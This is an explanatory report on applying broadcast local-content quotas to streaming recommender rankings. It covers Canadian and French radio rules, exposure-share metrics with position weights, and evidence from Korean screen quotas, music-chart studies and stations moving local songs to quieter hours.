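# Local content quotas for recommender rankings on streaming platforms

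## How a broadcast quota works and what a recommender changes

A local content quota is a law that requires a minimum share of what a broadcaster or cinema presents to be local works. The law defines which songs, films or programmes count as local, and the definition may depend on the nationality of the makers, the place of production or the language. Many countries impose broadcast quotas, which set a minimum share of airtime or screening time. Music and video streaming services hold large catalogues and use software to choose the few works that each user sees first. They have no airtime to divide, so a government that wants a similar rule for them has to decide what else the rule should count.

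### One station under a 35% quota

CKPM-FM was a commercial radio station in Port Moody, British Columbia. Like other Canadian commercial stations, it had to follow the Government of Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986* (1986). At least 35% of the popular songs that a station plays in a week must be Canadian, and the station must also reach 35% between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. The week begins on Sunday and each broadcast day runs from 6 a.m. to midnight, so songs played between midnight and 6 a.m. do not count. The quota counts "musical selections", which are uninterrupted pieces of a minute or more, so a two-minute song counts as much as a six-minute one. A Canadian selection counts only if the station plays all of it. Some formats have lower thresholds. *Canadian content requirements for music on Canadian radio*, published by the federal regulator, the Canadian Radio-television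 and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), gives 30% for stations that play mostly oldies and apply for the exception.

Each station first counts its own songs. On a form attached to the Government of Canada's regulations, it enters how many popular songs it played each day, how many were Canadian, and the percentage. The CRTC can ask for this form for any period, along with a list of the songs in the order they were played. Stations must also keep a programme log and a full audio recording for four weeks, which lets CRTC staff recount the songs.

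For the week of 15 to 21 October 2017, the CRTC (2020) found that CKPM-FM had reached 33.1% in the weekday hours, about two songs in every hundred below its quota. The station replied that its figure was 39%. It had filed some popular songs under special-interest music, a category with a lower quota, and its 39% covered both categories together. The CRTC found 332 selections in the wrong category or subcategory in that one week. The regulator also asked four times for the programme log, and the station eventually answered that a flood had destroyed it.

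CKPM-FM had also missed the quota in its previous licence term. The CRTC responded by shortening the station's next licence to four years and ordering an extra $600 contribution to Canadian music, which the station never paid. In 2020 the CRTC refused to renew the licence, though the missed quota was a small part of the reason. The station was also off the air, had been slow to disclose changes in its ownership and had paid none of its regular contributions.

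The CRTC has since stopped using short licences as a sanction. Under a procedure adopted in October 2025, it audits stations at random and after complaints (CRTC, 2025). It normally sends a warning letter first to a station that falls short. If that fails, it can add conditions or demand extra payments to music funds. For serious or repeated breaches, it can order on-air announcements, impose fines or issue mandatory orders. The last resort is suspension or loss of the licence. In August 2026, the CRTC (2026) moved existing stations to licences with no end date, although a consumer group objected that this would weaken accountability. The French regulator, Arcom, also begins with a letter. Its *Quotas for French-language songs in the second and fourth quarters of 2023* (2024) records a reminder to the station Oüi FM, which had played too few new productions in three successive months.

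The Canadian content rules have hardly changed. In *What's the CRTC even doing?*, Cridland (2026) quotes a radio group president who complained that "absolutely nothing has happened" in the year since hearings on modernising the rules.

A broadcast quota depends on the station having one schedule. Everyone tuned in at a given moment hears the same song, so a single list of songs describes what the station offered its whole audience, and anyone with a recording of the broadcast can check it.

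### How a learned recommender builds a list

Most large streaming services use a learned recommender, a system that ranks works for each user by scores predicted from past behaviour. A music app, for example, may have millions of songs, too many to assess each one closely, so a fast first stage picks perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as songs by artists the listener has played before, songs popular with people of similar habits, and new releases in a favourite genre. A second model then scores each candidate using the listener's history, the song's features and how other people responded to it. The score estimates some behaviour the company wants, such as the probability that the listener will play the song to the end.

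The system then sorts the candidates by score, often with a few adjustments (it may avoid placing one artist twice in a row), and displays the top of the list. It records which songs it showed, their positions, and which ones the listener played, skipped or saved. The company periodically retrains the model on these records and uses the retrained model to produce later lists.

No ranking rule can put a local song in the list if the song was not selected as a candidate. A song that never appears also leaves no record of plays or skips, so the model gains little evidence about who might like it. Engineers call this a feedback loop because recommendations shape listeners' behaviour, which becomes the next training data. By contrast, a radio programmer who follows the charts closely can still meet a 35% quota next week by scheduling more local songs.

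The other difference from radio is that streaming has no common schedule. Two people who open the same app at the same moment see different lists, and each may see another one an hour later. A service could fill 35% of all the places in its lists with Canadian songs by showing almost only Canadian songs to a third of its users and almost none to the rest. A rule therefore has to state whether the share must hold over all users together (an aggregate quota) or for each user separately (a per-user quota).

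### Five things a quota could count

The simplest kind of quota is a catalogue quota, which requires a minimum share of local works among the titles a service offers, whether or not anyone is shown them. *On Quotas as they are Found in Broadcasting Music* (Stein-Sacks, 2012), a review for the CRTC, describes a comparable rule for Canadian satellite radio. Operators had to include a minimum number of Canadian-produced channels in the subscription package, each with at least 85% Canadian content. The remaining channels had no quota, and subscribers could ignore the Canadian ones entirely.

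People may hear only a small share of what a streaming service offers. Tchéhouali (2020), in *Analysis of potential measures to support access and discoverability*, cites an estimate that 0.7% of the titles on Spotify in Canada accounted for 87% of the listening. If that is roughly right, a service could add many thousands of local songs with almost no effect on what its users hear.

A rule can instead require a service to spend part of its revenue on local production. The framework for programming expenditures that the CRTC (2026) published in May 2026 is an example. The money goes directly to producers, even if viewers never see the finished programme in the catalogue.

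A quota on slots is the closest equivalent to a radio quota. The regulator would take the lists that users saw and calculate the share of slots that local works held. This method counts the tenth slot the same as the first. A measure of exposure, which is the attention a work can expect from being shown, gives more weight to slots where people are more likely to look.

Actual listening or viewing comes last. It is closest to what cultural policy is meant to change, but users ultimately decide what they play, and a company that had to guarantee a share of listening would be legally responsible for their choices. The company does control exposure, because its own system determines what users are shown and where.

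Some of the five can easily rise while others barely change. A service might pay for a Canadian drama series, add it to the catalogue and show it to every subscriber in tenth place on a list. Spending, titles and slots would all go up, but exposure would increase only a little and viewing perhaps hardly at all.

Canadian policy uses the term "discoverability", which covers several of these quantities. Tchéhouali quotes a Quebec definition of it as the ability of a work to be found easily by people looking for it and to be suggested to people who don't know it exists. The CRTC (2026) adopted a discoverability framework in May 2026 that, according to Mondaq's *The CRTC releases three new policy decisions*, calls for measuring availability, prominence and consumption. Availability refers to titles and consumption to listening or viewing, while prominence could mean slots or exposure, depending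 on how the regulator measures it.

### Exposure share and the weight of a place

*Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) explains that exposure is scarce because only one item can hold first place in a list and users are more likely to inspect items near the top. Moving a local work up pushes another item down.

To turn this into a number, each place in the list receives a position weight, which reflects how likely users are to look there. The exposure share of local works is then their weighted showings divided by the weighted showings of all works:

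$$\text{exposure share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{lists}} \sum_{j} w_j \, x_j}{\sum_{\text{lists}} \sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here *j* is the place in the list, *w<sub>j</sub>* is its weight, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the work in that place is local and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every list that a stated set of users saw in a stated period. An exposure quota sets a minimum for the result.

A common choice of weight for place *j* in a ranked list is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *j*), which appears in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021). In a list of ten, the first place has weight 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29, and all ten add up to 4.54. If three of the ten works are local, they fill 30% of the slots. Their combined weight is 0.91 in the last three places, or 20% of the total, and 2.13 in the first three, or 47%.

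A single local work in first place gets 22% of the exposure, more than three local works at the bottom of the list combined. If the list has three local works, they can reach a 35% exposure share only if one of them is in first place, because the second, third and fourth places together get 34%.

These percentages depend on the weights, which are an assumption about how much attention each place gets. The table compares the formula above with a variant from *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020), in which the first two places count equally, and with a steeper curve, in which the weight is 1 divided by the place.

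| Places of the local works | Share of slots | 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *j*) | First two places equal | 1/*j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 30% | 20% | 18% | 11% |
| 2, 5, 8 | 30% | 29% | 34% | 28% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 47% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 only | 10% | 22% | 19% | 34% |

The logarithmic curve is popular partly because it is convenient. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) justifies it by its smoothness and favourable theoretical properties, not by evidence about listeners. Companies can measure attention instead. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines a position's weight as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Researchers can observe that fraction with eye-tracking or estimate it by swapping items between positions and measuring how clicks change. It will probably differ between a column of search results, a screen of film posters and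 a playlist that plays automatically. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) found no consensus on how to define exposure or how much position should matter. A law that let a company choose the weights would give it considerable control over whether it complied.

Research on fair ranking also uses a different measure of exposure, which a drafter could copy by mistake. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* defines a group's exposure as the average per item. Local works score high on that measure in a list with one local work in first place and nine foreign works below it, because the local work has an exposure of 1 and the foreign works average 0.39. However, the local work still has only 22% of the list's total exposure. The average helps assess whether a system treats individual works alike, whereas a quota concerns the share of total exposure that goes to local works.

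Radio law already gives some hours more weight than others, much as a recommender quota could give more weight to higher positions in a ranking. The weighting is rough: weekday daytime counts more because it has a separate 35% requirement, and the hours after midnight don't count at all.

### What quotas are for

Stein-Sacks sorted the official reasons for music quotas into culture and commerce. Governments want to secure income for domestic artists and companies, let audiences hear local work, maintain a national or regional identity, and keep a language alive. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* that when trade talks with the United States broke down in 2026, partly over Canada's streaming rules, Prime Minister Mark Carney appealed to culture and to French in particular. The aim affects which quantity to regulate, because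 a spending rule can secure income for producers but does little for a language if nobody hears the songs.

The standard objection is that quotas override what audiences choose. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB, 2025) asked for a radio quota of 25% and put the "natural level of consumption" at about 10%. One religious broadcaster told the CRTC (2026) that a 15% quota on special-interest music made its stations overplay some songs and air others that did not suit them, and the regulator let it use the standard 10% quota instead. The public seems to sympathize with both sides. In a 2020–21 Ipsos survey for the CRTC, 68% said future rules should not interfere with listeners' choice, while 53% wanted streaming services to support Canadian broadcasting.

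This is a serious objection to a binding quota, meaning a quota that raises the local share above what it would otherwise be, because each added local work displaces one that a programmer or model predicted people would prefer. Still, it is questionable to call any level of listening "natural". People choose among the works that reach them, and on a streaming service, a ranking trained on earlier choices strongly influences which works those are.

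## What broadcast and cinema quotas did to domestic output and audiences

A quota can change how many local works people make, how large an audience those works reach, or both. From 1966, South Korea's former limit on film imports allowed one imported film for every three Korean films screened. *The effects of protection in cultural industries* (Parc, 2016) found that the industry kept to this ratio, and foreign films made up about a quarter of the titles shown. Yet they sold 62.3% of the tickets on average between 1965 and 1986, and never less than 51.1%. At those averages, a foreign film drew about five times the audience of a Korean one, partly because Korean producers rushed out cheap films to earn import rights.

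The import rule, which ended in 1986, applied to titles, so it resembled a catalogue quota. Cinema and radio quotas apply to screen time and airtime, and most research on them is about whether guaranteeing that time led to larger audiences.

### South Korea halves its cinema quota

Korean cinemas also had to show Korean films for a minimum number of days a year. In July 2006, after trade negotiations with the United States, the government cut the minimum from 146 days to 73. Kim (2011) explains in *Impact of Cutback of Screen Quota in Korean Movie Market* that the real change was smaller, because cinemas could already obtain exemptions of up to 40 days, making the old minimum effectively 106 days. In practice, the quota fell from about 29% of the year to 20%.

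Kim compared films released in 2003–05 with those from 2007–09, leaving out 2006 because the rule changed halfway through that year and distributors reacted at once. They had been holding back Korean films that seemed unlikely to earn back their marketing costs, and released many of them in the second half of the year.

The number of Korean films rose 54% between the first period and the second, from 222 to 342, while their total admissions fell 11%, from 245.8 million to 218.9 million. Average admissions per film fell 42%, from 1,107,218 to 640,110, mostly because the audience was divided among more films. Even if total admissions had not fallen, the average would have dropped to about 719,000.

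The table adds two calculations to Kim's annual figures on how the market changed: the number of Korean films that cost at least 1 billion won (roughly $900,000) including marketing, and foreign film admissions, worked out from the Korean share.

| Year | Korean films released | Costing at least 1 billion won | Korean admissions (millions) | Foreign admissions (millions) | Korean share of admissions |
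|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 65 | not given | 64 | 56 | 53.5% |
| 2004 | 74 | not given | 80 | 55 | 59.3% |
| 2005 | 83 | 67 | 85 | 60 | 58.7% |
| 2006 | 108 | 83 | 98 | 56 | 63.8% |
| 2007 | 112 | 77 | 79 | 78 | 50.5% |
| 2008 | 108 | 70 | 64 | 87 | 42.1% |
| 2009 | 118 | 54 | 76 | 80 | 48.8% |

The growth in output came from very cheap films. Of the 83 Korean films released in 2005, 16 cost less than 1 billion won. In 2009, 64 of 118 did. The number of more expensive films rose until 2006 and then fell every year. The average production budget, excluding marketing, dropped from 2.73 billion won in 2005 to 1.56 billion in 2009. The cheap releases help explain why median admissions fell from 544,594 to 77,265.

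The annual figures suggest a smaller loss of audience than Kim's main comparison. They total about 230 million admissions to Korean films in 2003–05 and 219 million in 2007–09, a fall of 4%. The two counts probably differ because one assigns a film's whole run to the year of its release. On either count, Korean films lost market share mainly because foreign films sold many more tickets than before.

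### Did the smaller quota cause the fall?

Kim concludes that the quota cut reduced audiences for Korean films. The statistical tests show that the difference between the two periods is unlikely to be chance, but they can't separate the effect of the quota from that of anything else that changed after 2006. Kim's regression, which controls for each film's distributor and country of origin, has the same weakness because its quota variable marks every film released after the cut, whether Korean or foreign.

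Parc argues that cutting Korea's screen quota to 73 days had no noticeable effect. The number of Korean films stayed close to its earlier trend, which suggests that producers did not see the cut as a threat. Admissions to Korean films fell in 2007–09 but then recovered strongly, although the quota stayed the same. Parc also reasons that a harmful cut would have sent viewers to foreign films, but admissions to those were almost flat from 2008 onwards.

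Kim's annual figures make that last point less convincing. In 2007, the first full year under the smaller quota, foreign films gained about 22 million admissions and Korean films lost about 19 million. This looks like the switch from Korean to foreign films that Parc expected if the cut did harm. But a strong year for Hollywood or a weak one for Korean films could have produced the same pattern, so the figures don't show that the cut caused it.

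Parc first suggests that there were too few attractive Korean films. Investment in production fell sharply between 2006 and 2007 after years of growth. However, Parc also mentions the quota cut as one of the changes that made the business riskier for investors. Kim describes the quota as a minimum safety net for distributors of Korean films. If investors saw it that way too, the cut could have discouraged them and so contributed to the shortage of good films, even if no cinema had been showing Korean films just to comply.

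The recovery after 2009 is also hard to interpret, because public support grew after the quota shrank. Parc estimates that subsidies rose from 2–3% of the film industry's value added in the years up to 2006 to about 8% in 2007–11. Parc considers even 8% modest, and the comparable range for France in 2011 was 30–65%.

The effect of cutting the quota depends largely on whether the old quota was still making cinemas show more Korean films than they otherwise would have. Korean films sold more than half of all tickets in every year from 2003 to 2007, and 42% in 2008, the worst year. If cinemas gave them a similar share of screening days, most would have met even the old minimum without trying. Nobody can check this directly because, according to Parc, there are no data on daily screen use. An average could also hide some cinemas that relied on foreign films and showed more Korean ones only because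 of the quota.

Kim summarises a 2008 study by Park and Oh of what individual cinemas showed from 1993 to 2004. It found that the quota affected the proportion of foreign films only during the slump of 1993–98, and made no difference once Korean films became popular. The quota was cut in 2006, during the boom, so the cut's direct effect on programming was probably small.

Korean films' share of admissions had also changed before 2006 with no change in the quota, rising 28 percentage points from 25.1% in 1998 to 53.5% in 2003. Parc credits reforms that opened the industry to competition, along with investment by large Korean conglomerates that had learned from Hollywood studios how to finance, produce and distribute films. Whatever the exact reasons, factors other than a quota change could shift the market as much as it shifted after 2006.

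*The Effect of the Korean Screen Quota System on Box Office Performance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, also found that the quota did not help domestic films at the box office, while production budgets, reviews and the number of screens did. Controlling for the number of screens may have hidden part of the quota's effect, because a cinema quota is supposed to help films by getting them onto screens. In *The Effect of Screen Quotas on the Self-Sufficient Rate*, Lee and Bae found that the quota did not significantly predict the film market's "self-sufficiency ratio". They concluded that quotas may not be an effective way to limit foreign screenings.

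### Film markets across countries

A single change in one country offers limited evidence. *Effects of Trade Barriers and Cultural Distance on the Domestic Market Share* (Choi, Min and Park, 2019) used data on 30 countries from 2001 to 2013. It found that trade barriers had a statistically significant effect on the market share of domestic films, but a much smaller one than market size did. Cultural distance was also important.

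Researchers often compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent differences such as language, but also the influence of any trade barrier that stays the same throughout the period. Choi and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which are related to the trade barrier but assumed to have no separate influence on market share. Their estimate is reliable only if that assumption holds. Trade barriers are also a broader category than cinema quotas, so a government cannot use the result to predict what a quota of a given size would achieve.

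Ren (2011) reached a much more favourable conclusion in a doctoral thesis on six protective policies in 78 countries between 2000 and 2007. Protection overall was associated with more film production, a larger domestic market share, higher box office revenue and more screens. Quotas were the most beneficial of the six policies, contributing significantly to eight measures of performance. However, it is uncertain whether quotas caused these results, because producers in a large and growing film industry may have enough influence to win a quota.

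By contrast, *In Search of an Effective Trade Policy for the Film Industry*, which covers nine countries over forty years, advises governments to avoid import and screen quotas "at all costs" because they do not protect domestic film. The findings may differ because quotas constrained some markets more than others. A 20% quota changes little in a country whose own films sell half the tickets, but it could have a large effect where they sell 5%. A study that averages across both kinds of market may find a large effect, a small one or none, depending on which countries it includes.

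### Music charts in 22 countries

The best evidence that a quota can increase audiences comes from music. *Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010) uses about 1.2 million entries from singles charts in 22 countries between 1960 and 2007, and identifies the nationality of most of the artists. The charts gave ranks but not sales, so the paper assumes that sales are inversely proportional to rank, with the fifth song on a chart selling a fifth as much as the first. It then adds up these estimates to get the share of each country's music sales that went to its own artists.

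Across all the countries, this domestic share fell from the early 1960s to the mid-1980s and then recovered, rising from below 50% in the 1980s to almost 70% in 2007. By the paper's count, four of the countries had domestic quotas on radio: Australia, Canada, France and New Zealand.

To estimate the effect of quotas, Ferreira and Waldfogel related each country's domestic share to its quota in each year. A simplified form of their equation is:

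$$\ln s_{ct} = \alpha_c + \gamma_t + 1.49\,q_{ct} + \text{other factors}$$

Here *s* is domestic artists' share of sales in country *c* and year *t*, and *q* is the radio quota as a fraction of airplay. The term *α* captures permanent differences between countries, such as language, and *γ* captures changes that affected every country in the same year. The other factors are internet use and the arrival of regional or national MTV channels. According to this estimate, going from no quota to France's 40% raises the logarithm of the domestic share by about 0.6, which multiplies the share by about 1.8. A domestic share of 25% would rise to about 45%.

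That effect is large but imprecise. The paper's margin of error implies that a 40% quota could increase the domestic share by as little as a third, or could more than double it. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat 680 country-year combinations as separate pieces of evidence, while the effect of quotas rests on the history of four countries.

Ferreira and Waldfogel also tested whether radio quotas went with a higher domestic share for films, which would have suggested that some broader cultural trend was responsible. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was imprecise. It was negative and about as large as the positive one for music. They then tested whether a country's quota was related to its domestic music share five years earlier, since a link could mean that the rise in local music began before the quota. The relationship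 was close to zero for quotas, whereas internet use failed this check. The results make it less likely that quotas were just following an existing trend.

The charts are still a problem, because some of them reflected radio airplay as well as sales. The Canadian charts came from CHUM, a Toronto radio station, and MuchMusic, a music television channel. A station that must play more Canadian songs may well place more of them on its own chart, even if nobody buys an extra record. Some of the measured effect could therefore be airplay that the quota required.

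After a country introduced a quota, its music's share of sales abroad rose by a statistically significant 0.39 on the logarithmic scale, or nearly half. French music did well in Belgium, for example. This is evidence against the idea that quotas only support songs nobody wants. It is also puzzling, because French radio rules do not apply in Belgium, and the extra gain at home, where a quota should have the most effect, was not statistically significant. The quota may have helped French artists make records that also appealed to Belgians, or French music may have been becoming more popular in both countries for other reasons.

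Quotas can explain only a small part of the worldwide rise in domestic music. The rise also occurred in the United States, Sweden and Brazil, which had no radio quotas, and the four quota countries accounted for about 13% of recorded music sales in the sample in 2003. If the estimated effect is correct, removing every quota would have lowered the overall domestic share by roughly two percentage points, compared with a rise of about twenty since the 1980s. Ferreira and Waldfogel write that quotas "may explain part" of the growth, but the abstract of the journal version (2013) no longer mentions quotas.

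The data also stop just before streaming became common. Nesta's *The Fat Lady Sings for Airplay Quotas* compares the chart figures with legal downloads, streams and pirated music. In France and Canada, where Nesta thinks quotas had worked, domestic artists had a considerably smaller share online than in the charts, as one would expect if radio quotas mainly influenced radio listeners. However, the early online audience was probably younger and more technically skilled than the general public, and may have preferred foreign music anyway.

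Nesta found no such gap in Australia and New Zealand. Australian artists had 13% of sales at home in 2003–07 and New Zealanders had 16%, compared with 59% for Swedish artists in Sweden. Nesta infers from the two countries' low shares that their quotas were never very effective, but that doesn't follow, because the shares might have been even lower without quotas. Australia and New Zealand share a language with the two largest exporters of pop music, so their artists face more direct competition.

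### Canada's quota and the money that came with it

Canada introduced its radio quota in January 1971, but accounts of the original level differ. Freethought Blogs' *a syncretic idea criticized fifty years of canadian content laws* (2020) puts it at 25%, rising to 30% in 1980 and 35% in 1999, while A Journal of Musical Things' *The definintion of music CanCon needs an update. You can help* puts it at 30%.

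Canadian music did well in the decades that followed. By the mid-1990s, according to 99% Invisible's *The MAPL Test*, Canada had the sixth-largest music market in the world, ahead of several countries with many more people. But market size includes sales of foreign records, so the ranking is weak evidence of how Canadian artists were doing.

It is also hard to credit their success to the quota alone. When the government was considering the rule, broadcasters objected that Canadian recordings were too few and too poorly made. Stein-Sacks describes how public funding and contributions from broadcasters later gave Canadian artists larger budgets for recording and marketing. Grants also supported music videos, including one by the Halifax band Sloan. Better-funded records might have sold more even without a quota, though the funding might have achieved less if stations had been free to ignore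 those records.

The money came after the quota, so data from the 1970s could in principle isolate the quota's effect. But Stein-Sacks found no significant evaluations of results in the territories the review covered. Ferreira and Waldfogel have Canadian charts from before 1971, but they estimate one average effect for all four quota countries, and their Canadian data have the airplay problem described above.

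In New Zealand, local music fell below 2% of airplay after the government deregulated radio in the 1980s. The government then spent millions of dollars a year on grants, and commercial stations eventually played local music willingly. Stein-Sacks attributes this recovery to the funding and asks whether a quota would have worked as well. But Ferreira and Waldfogel count New Zealand among the countries with quotas. If Stein-Sacks is right about the cause, Ferreira and Waldfogel's estimate of the effect of quotas includes some of the effect of grants.

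In Quebec, French-language stations had to devote at least 65% of their popular vocal music to songs in French, but French-language albums made up only 30% of album sales in the province in 2010, the lowest level since at least 2006. English-language stations in the same market had no such language rule, and record shops had no quota. Canadian artists as a whole also lost market share as digital services grew. *The Road Ahead* (Davies, 2022), a paper for private broadcasters, cites the regulator's acknowledgement of this decline.

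### Other obstacles to isolating the effect

The supply of local music can influence the quota a government sets. Ukraine cut its radio quota from 50% to 25% in 2011, partly because stations argued that there was too little local music to fill half their airtime. If other governments respond to supply in the same way, countries with strong music industries will tend to have higher quotas even if the quotas have no effect.

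The bias can also run the other way if a government acts because local music is having an unusually bad period, since any return to normal will then look like a success for the new rule. The five-year check by Ferreira and Waldfogel offers some protection against both errors, but not against the effects of a grant programme that begins in the same year as the quota.

The level of a quota also says little about how much it demands. Suppose that local songs would get a share *s* of airtime if there were no rule. A quota of *q* then requires an increase of

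$$\max(0,\; q - s)$$

A 40% quota adds two percentage points at a station that would otherwise play 38% local music, 30 points at one that would play 10%, and nothing at one that already plays half local music. Most studies don't measure the local share without a quota (*s*), so they use the quota level (*q*) or record only whether a quota exists. Their estimates therefore mix stations and cinemas that had to change a great deal with others that didn't have to change, which would tend to hide a real effect on those that did.

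Even under a binding quota, domestic content may reach fewer people than the quota's percentage suggests. Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, found that many French stations adjusted their playlists in ways that reduced the audience for French-language songs. In Australia, where the quota for the main pop and rock formats was 25%, American artists recorded nine of the ten songs that commercial stations played most in a recent year, according to figures cited by Stein-Sacks.

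Around 2020–21, the Australian government loosened its television sub-quotas, which set separate minimums for types of programme such as drama. The pandemic was disrupting filming at the same time, so a fall in new drama hours over those years would not prove that the sub-quotas had been keeping production up. A convincing test would follow hours for several years after filming returned to normal and compare drama with programmes that had never had a minimum.

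### Effects on output and on audiences

There is little good evidence that a quota on airtime or screening time increases the number of works made. Korean producers released more films after the government halved the quota, although by 2009 they were making fewer films with substantial budgets. In France, Stein-Sacks cites a fall in French-language albums from 718 in 2003 to 158 in 2011, while radio was still subject to a French-language quota. Falling record sales and French singers' move towards English probably explain much of this decline, but the quota didn't prevent it. Ren's thesis is the main evidence that quotas do increase output, but it can't rule out that strong film industries make quotas more likely.

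The number of works may also be the wrong measure of a quota's effect. A station can fill a quota with a few popular songs, which gives companies a reason to spend more on likely hits but no particular reason to release more records. In Korea, the number of films barely changed after 2006 while spending per film fell, which fits this possibility. Grants and spending requirements affect production more directly than quotas do.

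The evidence that quotas raised domestic works' audience share is better, especially for music radio when radio was a main route to new songs. Ferreira and Waldfogel's estimate is probably in the right direction, but its size is very uncertain, and at least some of the measured effect may be due to subsidies or to the way charts were compiled. For cinema, the effect was probably small in Korea by 2006 because audiences already wanted Korean films. During the slump of the 1990s, the quota did change what cinemas showed, but domestic films still had only a quarter of admissions in 1998. Anyone proposing a new quota would therefore need to know what share local works get without it, which for a streaming service means measuring their share of exposure before the rule takes effect.

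## How broadcasters met quotas while limiting the audience for local works

A broadcast quota counts songs or minutes rather than listeners, so a station can meet it by playing local works when few people are listening. A 1994 French law required private stations to play at least 40% French-language songs, at a time when some played as few as 5%. According to Provendier and Victory's (2019) review for the National Assembly, *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées*, some stations then played sixty French songs in a row early in the morning.

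The regulator responded by counting only songs played at hours when many people listen. It also raised the minimum length of a play from one minute to two, according to Vie publique, but a shorter song still counted if the station played it in full. The current hours are 6 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. on weekdays, with a slightly later start at weekends, according to *La radio en 2024* (2025) by the French national music centre (CNM). That still leaves stations more than sixteen hours to choose from on a weekday, and far more people listen at breakfast than late in the evening.

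### Moving French songs to quieter hours

Suppose that a station has 300,000 listeners in each of four peak hours and 100,000 in each of the other twelve. If it plays 28% French songs at the peak and 44% the rest of the time, it averages 40% and meets the quota. But half of all listening takes place at the peak, so French songs get only 36% of the station's total listening.

Kyle and Niu looked for this pattern in 11.5 million plays on 34 French stations between January 2013 and April 2016. The data came from Yacast, which also supplies the regulator, and included the time of each play and the song's language and release date. They divided each day into quarter hours and matched these to audience figures from the ratings company Médiamétrie.

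One calculation compares the actual audience for French songs with the audience they would have reached if every station had played exactly its quota in every quarter hour. The actual audience was well below that level on private stations and above it on public stations. The gap was largest at stations with a 35% quota and smaller at those with a 40% quota.

This comparison can't show how much of the gap came from timing, because a station that plays too few French songs at all hours also falls below the benchmark. Most stations in the data fell short of their quotas in minutes. Some of that shortfall may come from Kyle and Niu's measure, which is a share of all music minutes, while the legal quota counts songs and leaves out instrumentals. But some stations do miss the legal quota. Puremédias' *L'Arcom met en demeure la radio Voltage* (2026) reports a formal warning to a dance station that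 averaged 28.8% in late 2025 against a quota of 35%.

Kyle and Niu's second test deals with timing directly. It estimates how the minutes of French music in a quarter hour change with the size of the audience:

$$\text{minutes}_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \ln(\text{audience}_{it}) + \delta\,\text{quota}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *i* is the station and *t* the quarter hour. *α* captures each station's usual programming, *quota* is 1 during the hours when the quota applies and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain. If *β* is negative, stations play less French music when more people are listening.

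A negative *β* could also mean that French music drives listeners away. To deal with this, Kyle and Niu used the hour, the month, and whether it was a weekday or a weekend as instrumental variables. People listen more while commuting and less during school holidays, whatever is on the radio, so audience changes that follow these patterns are not a reaction to the songs.

The table shows the results, with the effect of audience size converted to a doubling of the audience.

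| Minutes per quarter hour | French-language music | English-language music | Talk and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all hours | 3.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Change when the quota applies | +1.6 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Change when the audience doubles | −0.19 | −0.14 | +0.43 |

In another version of the estimate, the effect of the quota on French music is 1.4 minutes. Kyle and Niu also say that stations play about 10% less French music and 3% less English-language music when the audience is about 2.7 times as large. Stations play less music of both kinds partly because they run more talk and advertising at peak times.

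The contrast is sharper in a separate estimate for only the hours covered by the quota. When the audience doubled, stations played about 0.17 fewer minutes of French music per quarter hour, but no less English-language music. Almost all of the reduction was in French songs more than a year old, so stations seem to have kept recent French hits at peak times and moved older French songs to hours with fewer listeners.

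Even so, timing cancelled only part of the quota's benefit. When the audience was 2.7 times as large, French music lost roughly a sixth of the minutes that the quota appeared to add. Stations that gained listeners over the period shifted their French songs somewhat more than stations that lost listeners. Kyle and Niu suggest that shifting may be profitable, but note that the link need not be causal.

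### How far to trust the estimates

The estimated benefit of the quota is less reliable than the timing effect. Every station had a quota, and it applied during the same hours everywhere, so Kyle and Niu were comparing day with night. Fun Radio, for example, played very little French music once the quota hours ended. It might have played equally little during the day without a quota, but its night-time listeners probably have different tastes, and a station that must hold back English-language songs all day may play more of them at night. Comparing the last quarter hour before 10:30 p.m. with the first one after it would be more convincing, because the audience is nearly the same.

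The timing result depends on the assumption that the hour affects song choice only through audience size, but a breakfast show may also have a different mix of listeners or style of presentation. Public stations offer a partial check. They depend less on advertising and reached more people with French music than the benchmark. This fits the idea that private stations were protecting their revenue, although public stations also differ in format and in the quotas they face. The paper is a 2017 working paper that describes its results as early.

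More recent figures show that French-language songs are still played at peak times. CNM's *La diversité musicale en radio* (2025) weights each play on 65 stations by the station's audience in that quarter hour. In 2024, French-language songs made up 35% of plays but 41% of the audience-weighted total. They made up 38% of plays between 6 and 9 a.m., the same share as from 6 a.m. to 10:30 p.m.

These totals may not show what individual stations do. If the most popular stations play the most French music, its weighted share will be high even if each of them plays less of it at peak times. The panel also includes public stations. A regulator could separate the effect of station popularity from that of scheduling by calculating the unweighted and weighted shares for each station, and CNM already has the data.

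Changing the hours when a quota applies can also limit the shifting of local works to times with smaller audiences. CNM lists the quota hours for the comedy station Rire et Chansons as 6 to 10 a.m. and 5 to 8 p.m., roughly when radio audiences peak, so a station with those hours can't fill its quota in the middle of the day.

### Playing a few French songs many times

A station can also meet its quota by repeating very few local songs, which concentrates the audience for local music on those songs without reducing its total size. In *Amendement N° AC282*, Féron, Pouzol and colleagues (2015), members of the National Assembly, reported that on some stations ten songs made up as much as 75% of French-language plays in a month. They proposed that if a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the plays above that threshold should not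 count toward the quota. Parliament included a similar rule in a law of July 2016.

Suppose a station plays 10,000 songs a month, 4,000 of them in French, and its ten favourites account for 3,000 of the French plays. Half of 4,000 is 2,000, so under the amendment's wording 1,000 plays of the favourites stop counting, and the station's French share drops from 40% to 30%. It can return to 40% by replacing those 1,000 plays with other French songs. To keep playing its favourites as often, it has to add about 670 plays of other French songs and drop the same number of foreign ones.

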